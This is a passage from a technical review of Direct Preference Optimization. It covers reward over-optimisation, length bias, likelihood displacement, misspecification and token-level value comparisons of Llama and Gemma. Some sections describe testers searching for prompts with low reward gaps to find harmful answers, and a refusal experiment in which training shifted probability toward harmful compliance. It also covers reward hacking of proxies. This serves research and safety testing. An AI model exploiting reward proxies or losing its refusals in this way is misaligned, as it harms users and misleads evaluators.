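The example proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. In this case, ordinary training would start at the reference model and stay there, because the gradients from the two contradictory labels cancel at that point.

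Rafailov and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which they could track the probability of every possible answer. A small neural network chose a path through a tree with three options at each step. They trained it on three example paths, then gave it a single preference between two of them. All three losses moved a good deal of probability onto paths that appeared in neither the examples nor the preference, and the two compared paths usually became less likely. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noticeably different results, as expected if the data do not determine the outcome. A single comparison is an extreme case, though, and the data constrain a language model more tightly because it shares its parameters across thousands of comparisons.

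An explicit reward model has the same gaps in its knowledge, because the comparisons don't determine its score for $y_3$ either. The difference lies in the restraint. In RLHF the model pays the KL penalty on the answers it writes, so a drift towards $y_3$ costs something as soon as it begins. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, examined what takes the place of this penalty in DPO. For small gaps the loss on a pair is approximately

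$$-\log\sigma(z)\approx 0.69-\frac{z}{2}+\frac{z^2}{8}$$

The middle term widens the gap and the squared term limits it. If the compared answers were sampled from the current model, the squared term would push the model in the same direction as a KL penalty. With a fixed dataset, it does so only near the start of training. In an example with four answers, the two directions were close under a strong penalty, but they diverged quickly as $\beta$ became small and could even become opposed. As the model moves away from its starting point, the squared term also tends to lower the probability of both compared answers, which leaves more probability for answers that nobody has judged.

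It is still unclear how much of the observed decline comes from this. Nguyen and colleagues themselves cite earlier experiments in which poor data coverage could not convincingly explain why training on fixed pairs does worse than training on fresh answers. Limits on what a model of a given size can represent are another possible cause.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) gives developers a way to measure this missing information. DPO makes no allowance for uncertainty in its estimated reward. The paper's method trains several models on separate parts of the data, shifts their log-ratios so that they agree on average about the compared answers, and takes the lowest estimate for every answer. Suppose two such models reach the first and last rows of the table above. After the shift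 they agree on $y_1$ and $y_2$ but differ by a factor of more than 400 on $y_3$. Taking the lower value gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, so a high probability for $y_3$ in one model has no effect unless the other model also gives it a high probability.

Barla and colleagues prove that, with finitely many prompts and answers, the resulting model is competitive with any alternative model that the data cover well, whereas the guarantee for plain DPO needs data that cover every possible model. In practice, the method improved on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Disagreement between such models would also show which reward gaps the data support. A developer could check for this disagreement, but an outside tester normally has only one trained model.

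### Length and the bias that replaces it

Where the data leave the reward open, simple features of the answers can fill the space. Rafailov and colleagues tested this for length. They had each model write answers to held-out prompts and fitted a straight line that predicts the log-ratio from the number of tokens $|y|$:

$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\gamma\,|y|+\varepsilon$$

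Here $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is the part length doesn't explain. Length explained far more of the variation in the one-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. It also explained more in models that had stayed close to their reference model. The researchers suspect that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from its reference model, relies on the simplest feature that helps to fit the data.

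Some correlation between log-ratio and length is unavoidable. A model's own answers have positive log-ratios on average, and these add up over tokens, so longer answers tend to have higher log-ratios even if nobody prefers them. Differences in this correlation between models are therefore more informative than the correlation itself. The effect still matters to a tester, because a harmful answer is usually much longer than a refusal. If each token adds 0.05 on average, a 20-token refusal gets 1 and a 200-token harmful answer gets 10, so the refusal's log-ratio minus the harmful answer's is −9 because of length alone.

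When Rafailov and colleagues added a published length correction to the training of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the model still over-optimised. Close to the reference model, it did worse than the uncorrected one. Length is evidently only one of the features that training can exploit.

Lamparth and colleagues show where the pressure can go instead. They trained a chat model with three billion parameters by reinforcement learning against an explicit reward model and subtracted a charge for every token. These are averages over four runs without the charge and four with the highest one:

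| | No length charge | Highest length charge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The length penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the overconfidence and the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging makes answers longer, and reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so a length penalty discourages hedging.

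They also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect the problem, even for an evaluator who knows the true reward. The proof constructs four reference models for which a length correction looks identical on the fixed set. After training, one model improves cleanly, one improves but picks up another bias, one gets worse by exploiting another bias, and one simply gets worse. The outcomes differ because length correlates differently with other features, including quality, in each reference model's answers, and a fixed set drawn from elsewhere doesn't contain that information. Evaluators have to look at answers from the trained model and track several features at once. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough to rule out substitution.

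The experiment used an explicit reward model. For DPO, the argument is theoretical. Lamparth and colleagues extend their framework to it by treating the implicit reward as the reward to be corrected. The length correction that failed to stop over-optimisation in the Pythia experiment is, at the ideal optimum, the same kind of per-token penalty. Substitution could explain that failure, but nobody measured confidence in that experiment.

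### Prompts on which people disagree

A further ambiguity affects comparisons between prompts. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people's choices are equally noisy everywhere. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise $q(x)$ vary with the prompt:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right)$$

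If the noise in people's choices, $q$, varies between prompts, those choices determine only the ratio of the reward difference to $q$. Suppose the true difference between two answers is 1 at each of two prompts. At a clear prompt with $q=0.5$, 88% of people pick the better answer, but at a vague one with $q=2$ only 62% do. A perfectly trained DPO model would have reward gaps of 2 and 0.5, even though the true differences are equal. The sign of the gap still shows which answer is better, but a tester who sorts prompts by the size of the gap is partly sorting them by how much people disagree, and a search for low gaps will favour vague or contested requests.

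More yes-or-no choices wouldn't solve this, since any number of them fits a large difference with much noise as well as a small difference with little noise. Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimate a noise level for each prompt from its features and from ratings of how strongly people preferred an answer. They also divide each log-ratio by the length of the answer, because they prove that variation in length alone can make one prompt look noisier than another. With an eight-billion-parameter model, a separate reward model rated their model's answers above those of a DPO model on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when they held the noise level constant. The estimates seem useful, but these results come from single training runs, and the researchers caution that the estimated noise may partly reflect difficult tasks or errors in their own models.

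### Optimising the prompt instead of the weights

All these experiments optimise a model's weights or select among its answers. A tester who searches for prompts changes only the input. The log-ratio still correctly measures what training changed, but the search can find prompts where that change poorly predicts what people prefer.

Part of the theory carries over for simple statistical reasons. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. Selecting extreme values of the proxy also selects extreme noise, with the true value and the noise contributing in proportion to their variances. Suppose the true gaps across prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. A prompt with a measured gap of −5 lies 10 below the mean,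 and on average half of this is error, so its expected true gap is 0. Averaging over four wordings of each answer would cut the error variance to a quarter if the errors were independent, and the expected true gap at a measured −5 would then be −3. An error shared by all the wordings, such as one due to length, would remain.

In this simple model, a lower measured gap always means a lower expected true gap, so the search still makes progress, though less than it appears to. The quality curves from weight training, however, turn downwards, which requires errors that grow as the optimisation proceeds. The null-space argument gives a reason to expect such errors in prompt search too, because the comparisons constrain the reward less as the search moves further from the training data.

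The length effect concerns the log-ratio, so it should also apply to unusual prompts, though the experiment used ordinary ones. By analogy with bias substitution, a search that uses a length-corrected gap may collect prompts where some other distortion makes the gap low. The hump-shaped formulas do not apply to prompt search, because their horizontal axis is the distance that training has moved the model, and a prompt search does not move the model.

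None of these studies involved a search for prompts, so none tests over-optimisation in that setting. Xie and colleagues did run a search guided by the gap, and it found real failures, so the signal has some value. But a success rate isn't enough to determine whether the lowest gaps correspond to the worst behaviour. To find out, researchers would have to keep both models fixed, push the search to lower and lower gaps, and have independent judges rate the answers at each stage. Such a test would be relatively easy for this field, because a tester can have the model answer any prompt the search finds and read the result.

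## When training widens the gap but worsens the model

Missing comparisons only make bad solutions possible, but two other problems push training towards them. A training step on some answers also affects others, and a model can express only a limited range of rewards. In both cases, the loss falls and the average gap on the training pairs grows while the model's behaviour gets worse.

### How both answers can lose probability

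Because the DPO loss depends only on the reward gap, it falls when the preferred answer gains probability, and it can fall just as much when the preferred answer loses probability but the rejected one loses more. Here are two possible results of training in an invented case with three answers:

| | Before training | Outcome 1 | Log-ratio | Outcome 2 | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | 50% | 80% | 0.47 | 20% | −0.92 |
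| Rejected answer | 40% | 8% | −1.61 | 2% | −3.00 |
| Third answer | 10% | 12% | 0.18 | 78% | 2.05 |
| Reward gap, preferred minus rejected | | | 2.08 | | 2.08 |

The gap and the loss are identical in the two outcomes, but in Outcome 2 the model gives the preferred answer less than half as often as before and mostly gives an answer that no rater has seen. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) makes the general point that two models can improve equally on the same preference objective while moving probability to very different answers.

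Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for cases where training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, recorded a clear case. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a model with 355 million parameters, on 100 preference pairs from HH-RLHF. These are the average log-probabilities:

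| Passes through the data | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The last column doesn't subtract the reference model's log-probabilities, but those never change, so the reward gap also grew by 116.9 between the first row and the last, while the log-probability of the preferred answers fell by 61.1. A thousand passes is far more than developers normally use.

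A text with a log-probability of −247 already had a negligible probability, so its decline frees almost no probability for other answers. The decline matters because similar texts probably became less likely too, and the log-probabilities of two answers don't show what the model writes instead.

### Training on a single word

To see where the probability goes, Razin and colleagues reduced the problem to one prompt and one-token answers. The prompt asked whether the model would say a certain statement. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO to prefer one word to another, and repeated this with up to ten different prompts. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability between any two training steps, averaged over the runs:

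| Model | Preferred and rejected word | Probability of the preferred word | Notable words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | other spellings of "no"; "Yes" |

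The change in the first row is harmless, because the model still agrees and only changes the spelling. In the other three, some of the probability went to words with a different or even opposite meaning. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples or to the length of the answers, but neither can explain a result from a single training example with one-token answers.

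The worst effects were often brief. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 after five training steps, on average across eight runs, all with a steadily falling loss. By step 25, "Yes" was no longer among the words that had gained most, and the probability of "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90. In Llama-3-8B, the probability of "Sure" dipped during training but by step 100 was 0.86 higher than at the start. These runs show that DPO can push a model towards the opposite of what it should learn, but the final model had usually moved in the intended direction.

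### Why similar answers cause it

A training step changes both the token rows $U_v$ and the hidden representation $h$, whose inner product is the score of token $v$. The change to the rows helps the preferred token: Razin and colleagues prove that in this one-word setting its probability could never fall if the representation stayed fixed. The trouble comes from the change to $h$, which moves in the direction $U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}$. That move changes the score of every token $v$ in proportion to

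$$\langle U_v,\;U_{y^+}-U_{y^-}\rangle$$

Suppose, for simplicity, that the rows record only how strongly a word expresses agreement: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction −1 − (−2) = 1, towards agreement. A unit step lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" grows by 1, as intended, but "Yes" gains the most. When two answers are similar, what they have in common cancels in the subtraction, and the remaining difference may point in a direction unrelated to the preferred answer.

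The real rows partly fit this account. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the rows for "No" and "Never" has a length of 0.16 along the row for "No" and 3.14 at right angles to it. In OLMo-1B the two lengths are much closer, at 1.62 and 2.26, yet "No" lost four times as much probability as in Gemma-2B. The geometry explains how displacement can happen, but these two lengths don't predict its size.

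With longer answers, the representations at all positions matter. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden representations from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

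A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement. If the preferred answer's sum $H^+$ is (2, 1), a rejected answer with the same sum scores 5 − 5 = 0, and one with a sum at right angles to $H^+$ scores 0 − 5 = −5. In the exact formula, each product of two representations has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to one because, on average, more than 69% of the coefficients were positive in the models they checked.

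They tested the CHES score on two preference datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm. They ranked the pairs by score, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the higher a group's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost, without exception. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred answers gained probability. Two simpler measures, the number of edits that turn one answer into the other and the similarity of the final representations, didn't predict displacement.

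Part of this success may be due to length. A rejected answer with twice as many tokens might have a sum of (4, 2), which raises the score in the example from 0 to 5 without any change in content. In the high-scoring pairs, the rejected answer was often longer. The comparison didn't include length alone as a predictor. For their safety experiment, Razin and colleagues switched to a version of the score that averages over tokens instead of summing.

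### Refusal training that reduced refusals

In that experiment they took two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests and tried to make them refuse more. The prompts were 435 unsafe requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. A refusal always counted as better than a non-refusal. When both answers were of the same kind, an explicit reward model chose between them. DPO on 85% of the prompts had the opposite of the intended effect:

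| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, and they fell by similar amounts on held-out test prompts. The data never rewarded the model for complying when it could refuse. But because the models already refused so often, both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. Most of the training therefore taught the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and probability moved from refusals to harmful answers.

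Razin and colleagues then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. Training on these raised the refusal rate. Filtering worked as long as they kept no more than about 15% of the pairs. Adding a term to the loss that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but it raised refusals less than filtering did.

This evidence for the score is weaker than it looks. About 370 pairs were available for training, so 5% is 18 or 19 pairs, less than one batch of 32. The filtered run therefore made about one update, compared with around a dozen on the full data. Fewer updates would limit the damage whichever pairs remained, so training on a random 5% would have been a useful control. The number of updates can't explain why refusals rose above their starting level, though. Better pairs probably explain the rise, since pairs with one refusal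 and one non-refusal tended to have the lowest scores. A developer could find such pairs from the judge's labels alone, without computing CHES. Training on human-labelled pairs of this kind, with answers from a variety of models, also caused no displacement, although it used a lower learning rate.

Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many chat models, and they don't suggest that it usually has this effect. Displacement itself is common, however. *ACPO* (2026) reports it in models that process both images and text, where the implicit reward of the preferred answer rose briefly and then fell, while that of the rejected answer also fell. Its method directs most of the training pressure at the rejected answer. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) instead replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference model.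 *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still described displacement as a critical issue for DPO and its variants.

### Rewards that a model cannot express

The second problem would remain even with unlimited preference data, no labelling errors and perfect optimisation. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee describe it in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*.

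Gopalan (2025), in *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, explains that the derivation of DPO is exact only if each of the model's output probabilities can be adjusted independently. Real models have a few billion parameters, whereas a reward function has a separate value for every possible prompt and answer. The implicit rewards that a model can express therefore form a small, curved surface within the space of all rewards. This restriction is a different problem from missing comparisons, which leave the model too much freedom.

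If the true reward $r^*$ isn't on this surface, DPO picks the point on it that best reproduces the raters' choices. Let $p_r(a\succ a')$ be the Bradley-Terry probability that people choose answer $a$ over $a'$ under reward $r$, and let $n_{a,a'}$ be the number of times the data compare the two. For one prompt, DPO with unlimited optimisation finds

$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(a\succ a')\,\Vert\,p_r(a\succ a')\big)$$

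where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards the model can express. This is a projection in which the counts act as weights, so an error on a common pair costs more than an equally large error on a rare one. When the true reward is on the surface, the weights don't matter, because every term can be zero at once. Otherwise the result depends on which pairs the developers happened to collect.

### A model with one parameter

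Gopalan and colleagues show how badly this can turn out with one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta=0$, so each answer starts at a third. With $\beta=1$, the true reward calls for the following differences:

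| Pair | True difference in reward | Difference the model can express | Value of $\theta$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus C | 1 | $\theta$ | 1 |
| B minus C | 2 | $-\theta$ | −2 |
| B minus A | 1 | $-2\theta$ | −0.5 |

No value of $\theta$ fits all three, so DPO has to compromise, and the counts decide where:

| | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
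| DPO, 50 comparisons of A with C and 5 of each other pair | 0.40 | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| DPO, 10 comparisons of each pair | −0.43 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |

In the second row, the many comparisons between A and C increase $\theta$. That makes A more likely, but the same parameter also controls B, the best answer, which becomes the least likely of the three. A developer watching the training statistics would still see improvement. The average loss falls from 0.693 to 0.669, and the average gap between chosen and rejected answers rises from 0 to about 0.1, because five out of six comparisons are between A and C, the only pair the model ranks correctly.

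RLHF with an accurate reward model can't lower the average reward in this way, even with the same single parameter. Leaving the model unchanged is always an option and incurs no KL penalty, so any other solution must have a higher average reward to offset its penalty.

Collecting every pair equally often helps in the third row but does not always improve the model. Suppose the reference model has $\theta=2$, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO again lowers $\theta$ by 0.43, and the probabilities become 80%, 3% and 17%. The average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The gap between B and A has the right sign and is about 0.85, the same as in the successful run. The model gets worse because most of the probability that A loses goes to C, the worst answer.

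Displacement does not occur in the unbalanced example, where one answer in the reversed pair A and B gains probability and the other loses it. The example also does not depend on any particular training algorithm, because it concerns the exact minimum of the loss.

### Adding room for the true reward

AuxDPO, the repair proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, which is added to the answer's implicit reward inside the loss but isn't part of the language model. If these numbers were unrestricted, they could fit the preferences by themselves, and the model would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only combinations of these numbers that wouldn't change the solution RLHF would reach, at least for small changes to the model.

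In the three-answer example, starting from $\theta=0$, this rule requires the extra numbers for A and B to be equal. If both are $c$ and the one for C is zero, the differences in the table become $\theta+c$, $-\theta+c$ and $-2\theta$. With $\theta=-0.5$ and $c=1.5$, all three match the differences in true reward exactly. The counts no longer matter, and the average true reward rises to 1.20.

For a realistic test, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with several methods and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions. They trained either on UltraFeedback or on pairs made from other MMLU-Pro questions. The table includes IPO and DPOP, a variant of DPO meant to keep the preferred answer's probability from falling.

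| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

After training on UltraFeedback, the DPO model did worse than the starting model in several subjects, including history (32.6% against 38.1%) and law (23.6% against 27.3%). AuxDPO improved on the starting model in both.

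The gains are large, but the theory may not explain them. In the small example, the extra numbers can be nonzero because three answers share one parameter. A model with eight billion parameters has far more parameters than the dataset has answers, so the exact rule probably forces all the extra numbers to zero, which would turn AuxDPO back into DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues enforce the rule only approximately, one batch at a time, and take a separate step to keep the numbers from shrinking to zero. The method they tested therefore differs noticeably from the one they analysed. AuxDPO also clearly beat DPO when they allowed only a small part of the model to change, which supports their explanation because a shortage of parameters should do the most harm in that setting.

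### What a positive gap leaves out

The reward gap compares only two specific answers, so it doesn't show how much probability the model gives to any others. A large positive gap therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour at a prompt, even if both log-ratios are exactly right and the wording of the answers doesn't distort the comparison.

In the first invented case, the preferred answer could be a refusal, the rejected answer a harmful one that a tester wrote, and the third a different harmful answer. The tester would measure a gap of 2.08 between the refusal and the rejected answer in both outcomes. The gap between the refusal and the third answer is 0.29 in Outcome 1 and −2.97 in Outcome 2. The tester could detect the failure from this second gap, but only if they had thought of the third answer.

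The refusal experiment shows the same contrast on a larger scale. The odds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from about 2.9 to 0.5. If we treat its overall refusal rates as probabilities at a single prompt, this fall corresponds to a gap of about −1.8 between all refusals and all other answers. Meanwhile, training widened the gap on the preference pairs, most of which consisted of two refusals. The gap can therefore detect displacement if the unacceptable answer belongs to the group that gained probability.

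Looking at the two log-ratios separately helps a little, because if both are negative, other answers must have gained probability. But the average log-ratio of answers sampled from the reference model is never positive, so a negative value for a typical answer is normal even in a well-trained model. Sampling answers from both models at the same prompt and counting the refusals is more informative, and it doesn't require guessing the harmful answer in advance. This can still miss rare failures. If a model complies 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no compliant answer.

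## Searching for the highest-reward words: Llama and Gemma compared

A tester who measures the gap between two chosen answers can miss a third that has gained most of the probability. Scoring every possible answer would solve this, but it is feasible only for single-token answers, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion answers of two tokens. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this exhaustive search for explicit reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

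One developer trained reward models from both Llama and Gemma on the same preference data. The Llama-based model scored variants of "Freedom" highest, while the Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) traced this difference to the language models themselves by using the log-ratio of Llama's and Gemma's probabilities as a reward.

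### A reward between unrelated models

Every trained model is optimal for its own implicit reward, however it was trained, and this holds even when the two models compared come from different companies. Let $p$ be the probability that Gemma starts its answer with a given token, and $q$ the probability that Llama does. Training Gemma to the exact optimum on the reward $\log q-\log p$ with $\beta=1$ would produce Llama. Swapping the two models flips the sign of the reward.

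The mathematics requires that both models assign probabilities to the same set of answers, and that neither assigns zero probability to an answer the other might generate. Llama and Gemma don't meet the first condition because their vocabularies differ. The ranking covers 85,517 tokens, presumably those in both vocabularies, which is about two thirds of Llama's vocabulary and a third of Gemma's.

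The bigger change is that the log-ratio no longer isolates the effect of training, as it does when a developer has trained one model from the other. Nobody trained Llama from Gemma, so their log-ratio combines every difference between them, including the text they learned from, their raters' preferences, their formatting habits and how they split words into tokens. The result has the units of a reward, but no training run ever used that reward.

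### Why the highest log-ratios are junk

The obvious next step is to sort the tokens by log-ratio. Christian and colleagues warn that this can give extreme scores to "junk" tokens that neither model would ever write. Two invented tokens show the problem and their correction:

| | Probability under Gemma ($p$) | Probability under Llama ($q$) | Log-ratio | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-9}$ | 6.9 | $3.5\times10^{-9}$ |
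| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.35 |

Token 1's log-ratio is five times Token 2's, but Llama would write Token 1 about once in a billion answers, and Gemma even less often. Any user would notice the difference Token 2 makes.

Junk tokens tend to get the highest rewards for two reasons. First, training barely penalises a model for giving an irrelevant token a probability of $10^{-9}$ instead of $10^{-12}$, so these tiny values are poorly determined. Second, there are so many junk tokens that some will have large log-ratios by chance. If the log-ratios of 85,000 improbable tokens were pure noise, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the largest would typically be almost 9. A token that Llama writes half the time would reach 9 only if Gemma gave it a probability of about 0.006%.

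With real models, the token with the highest log-ratio can be one that both models give almost no probability. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) generated text by choosing tokens with a high log-ratio between their probabilities under a large language model and a small one. In one of their examples, "1961" was a correct continuation, but "NetMessage" had the highest log-ratio, 10.6, with a probability of $3\times10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8\times10^{-14}$ under the small one. To prevent such choices, they only considered tokens that the large model gave at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token.

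Mitchell and colleagues saw the same risk when they multiplied a small trained model's probabilities by the ratio between a large pretrained model and a small pretrained one. Yet filtering out the ratios of improbable tokens made little difference. The mildest filter reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and two stricter ones increased them to about 0.35. This is probably because they sampled from the combined model, where a token with a probability of $10^{-12}$ remains very rare even if the ratio multiplies it by a thousand. A search for the highest log-ratio instead selects the token with the highest ratio, however improbable it is.

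### Weighting by probability

Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities and call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

$$s=\tfrac12\,(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

For Token 2 this gives 0.25 × 1.39, or 0.35, about a hundred million times the score of Token 1. To score highly, a token now needs both a large log-ratio and a reasonable probability under at least one model. Li and colleagues' cut-off uses only one model's probabilities, so it would discard a token that Gemma writes 30% of the time and Llama 0.1% of the time. The corrected score for that token is −0.86, among the strongest differences a search is likely to find.

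The drawback of the correction is that $s$ is no longer the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. If one token's probability rises from 10% to 40% and another's from 1% to 4%, their log-ratios are equal, but the second token's corrected score is only a tenth of the first's. The corrected score measures how much a token contributes to the visible difference between two models. It still has the same sign as the log-ratio, so a token with a positive score always has a higher implicit reward than one with a negative score.

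To check the score, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". After training on 360 prompt-answer pairs, the model gave one of the ten words on all nine held-out prompts. They then compared it with the original Gemma using eight candidate scores. With prompts in the chat format used for training, four of the eight, including the corrected score, ranked the ten words as the top ten. Without that format, the corrected score did as well as a version weighted by $q$ alone, and they chose the corrected score because it treats the two models symmetrically.

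This was an easy test because the training made the ten words very probable, which helps any score that rewards probability. The test also compared a model with its own starting point, so it doesn't show how well the score separates differences in values from other differences between unrelated models.

### "Freedom" and "Love"

For the question about the greatest thing ever, these are the corrected scores of three tokens when the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 is compared with Gemma 2 models of different sizes. All are chat versions, and a positive score means that Llama gives the token more probability:

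| Gemma 2 model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Two asterisks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 0.50 | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | −0.01 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | −0.00 |

"Freedom" has the highest score of all 85,517 tokens in each comparison, and "Love" has the lowest in two of them. In the first, the asterisks that open bold text have the lowest score. Christian and colleagues extended the comparison to 21 pairs, each matching one of seven Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to one of three Gemma models. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair. "Love" was always among the bottom two tokens, and "Freedom" was near the top in 17 pairs.

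Like the reward gap, the corrected scores compare two models and do not show how either behaves on its own. The higher score for "Freedom" therefore does not mean that Llama answers "Freedom" more often than "Love". If Llama gave "Love" 39% and "Freedom" 30%, while Gemma gave them 99% and 0.005%, the corrected scores would be −0.64 for "Love" and 1.31 for "Freedom". These are almost exactly the scores in the last row of the table, yet "Love" would be the more common answer in both models.

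The gap between the two words grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model. Christian and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is robust. The Llama model is the same in all three rows of the table, so the rising score of "Freedom" must come from Gemma assigning the word less probability. A larger Gemma that concentrated its probability on a single answer would produce this trend even if its most probable answer stayed the same. Formatting may also contribute, because the search counts only the first token, and a model that starts its answer with asterisks may well write "Love" next.

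Word fragments cause a similar problem. The 15 tokens that most distinguish the small Llama model from the small Gemma include "Cur", "Har", "Lib" and "Wis", probably the beginnings of "Curiosity", "Harmony", "Liberty" and "Wisdom". If one model's vocabulary contains "Harmony" as a single token and the other's splits it into pieces, "Har" will distinguish the two models even when both give the word equally often.

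The 21 pairs involve only ten models and one question, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. Christian and colleagues therefore also used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and a psychologists' dictionary of words for two broad kinds of value. Agency covers individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion covers relationships ("family", "friendship"). On questions about the best thing, a small Llama model ranked agency nouns higher than a small Gemma model did, and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher. On questions about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that just used certain words more often would rank them higher on both kinds of question, so the reversal is good evidence of a difference in values. The pretrained versions of the two models showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before any preference training.

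### The same pattern in explicit reward models

The ten explicit reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, differed in the same way. On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing. The effect was medium-sized. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The difference between the families is again one of degree, since communion words outnumber agency words in both.

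A second dictionary, which covers five moral values, gave less clear results. Words for authority, loyalty and sanctity ranked higher in the same model family whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. Their scores may reflect a general tendency to rate these words highly as answers, whatever the question.

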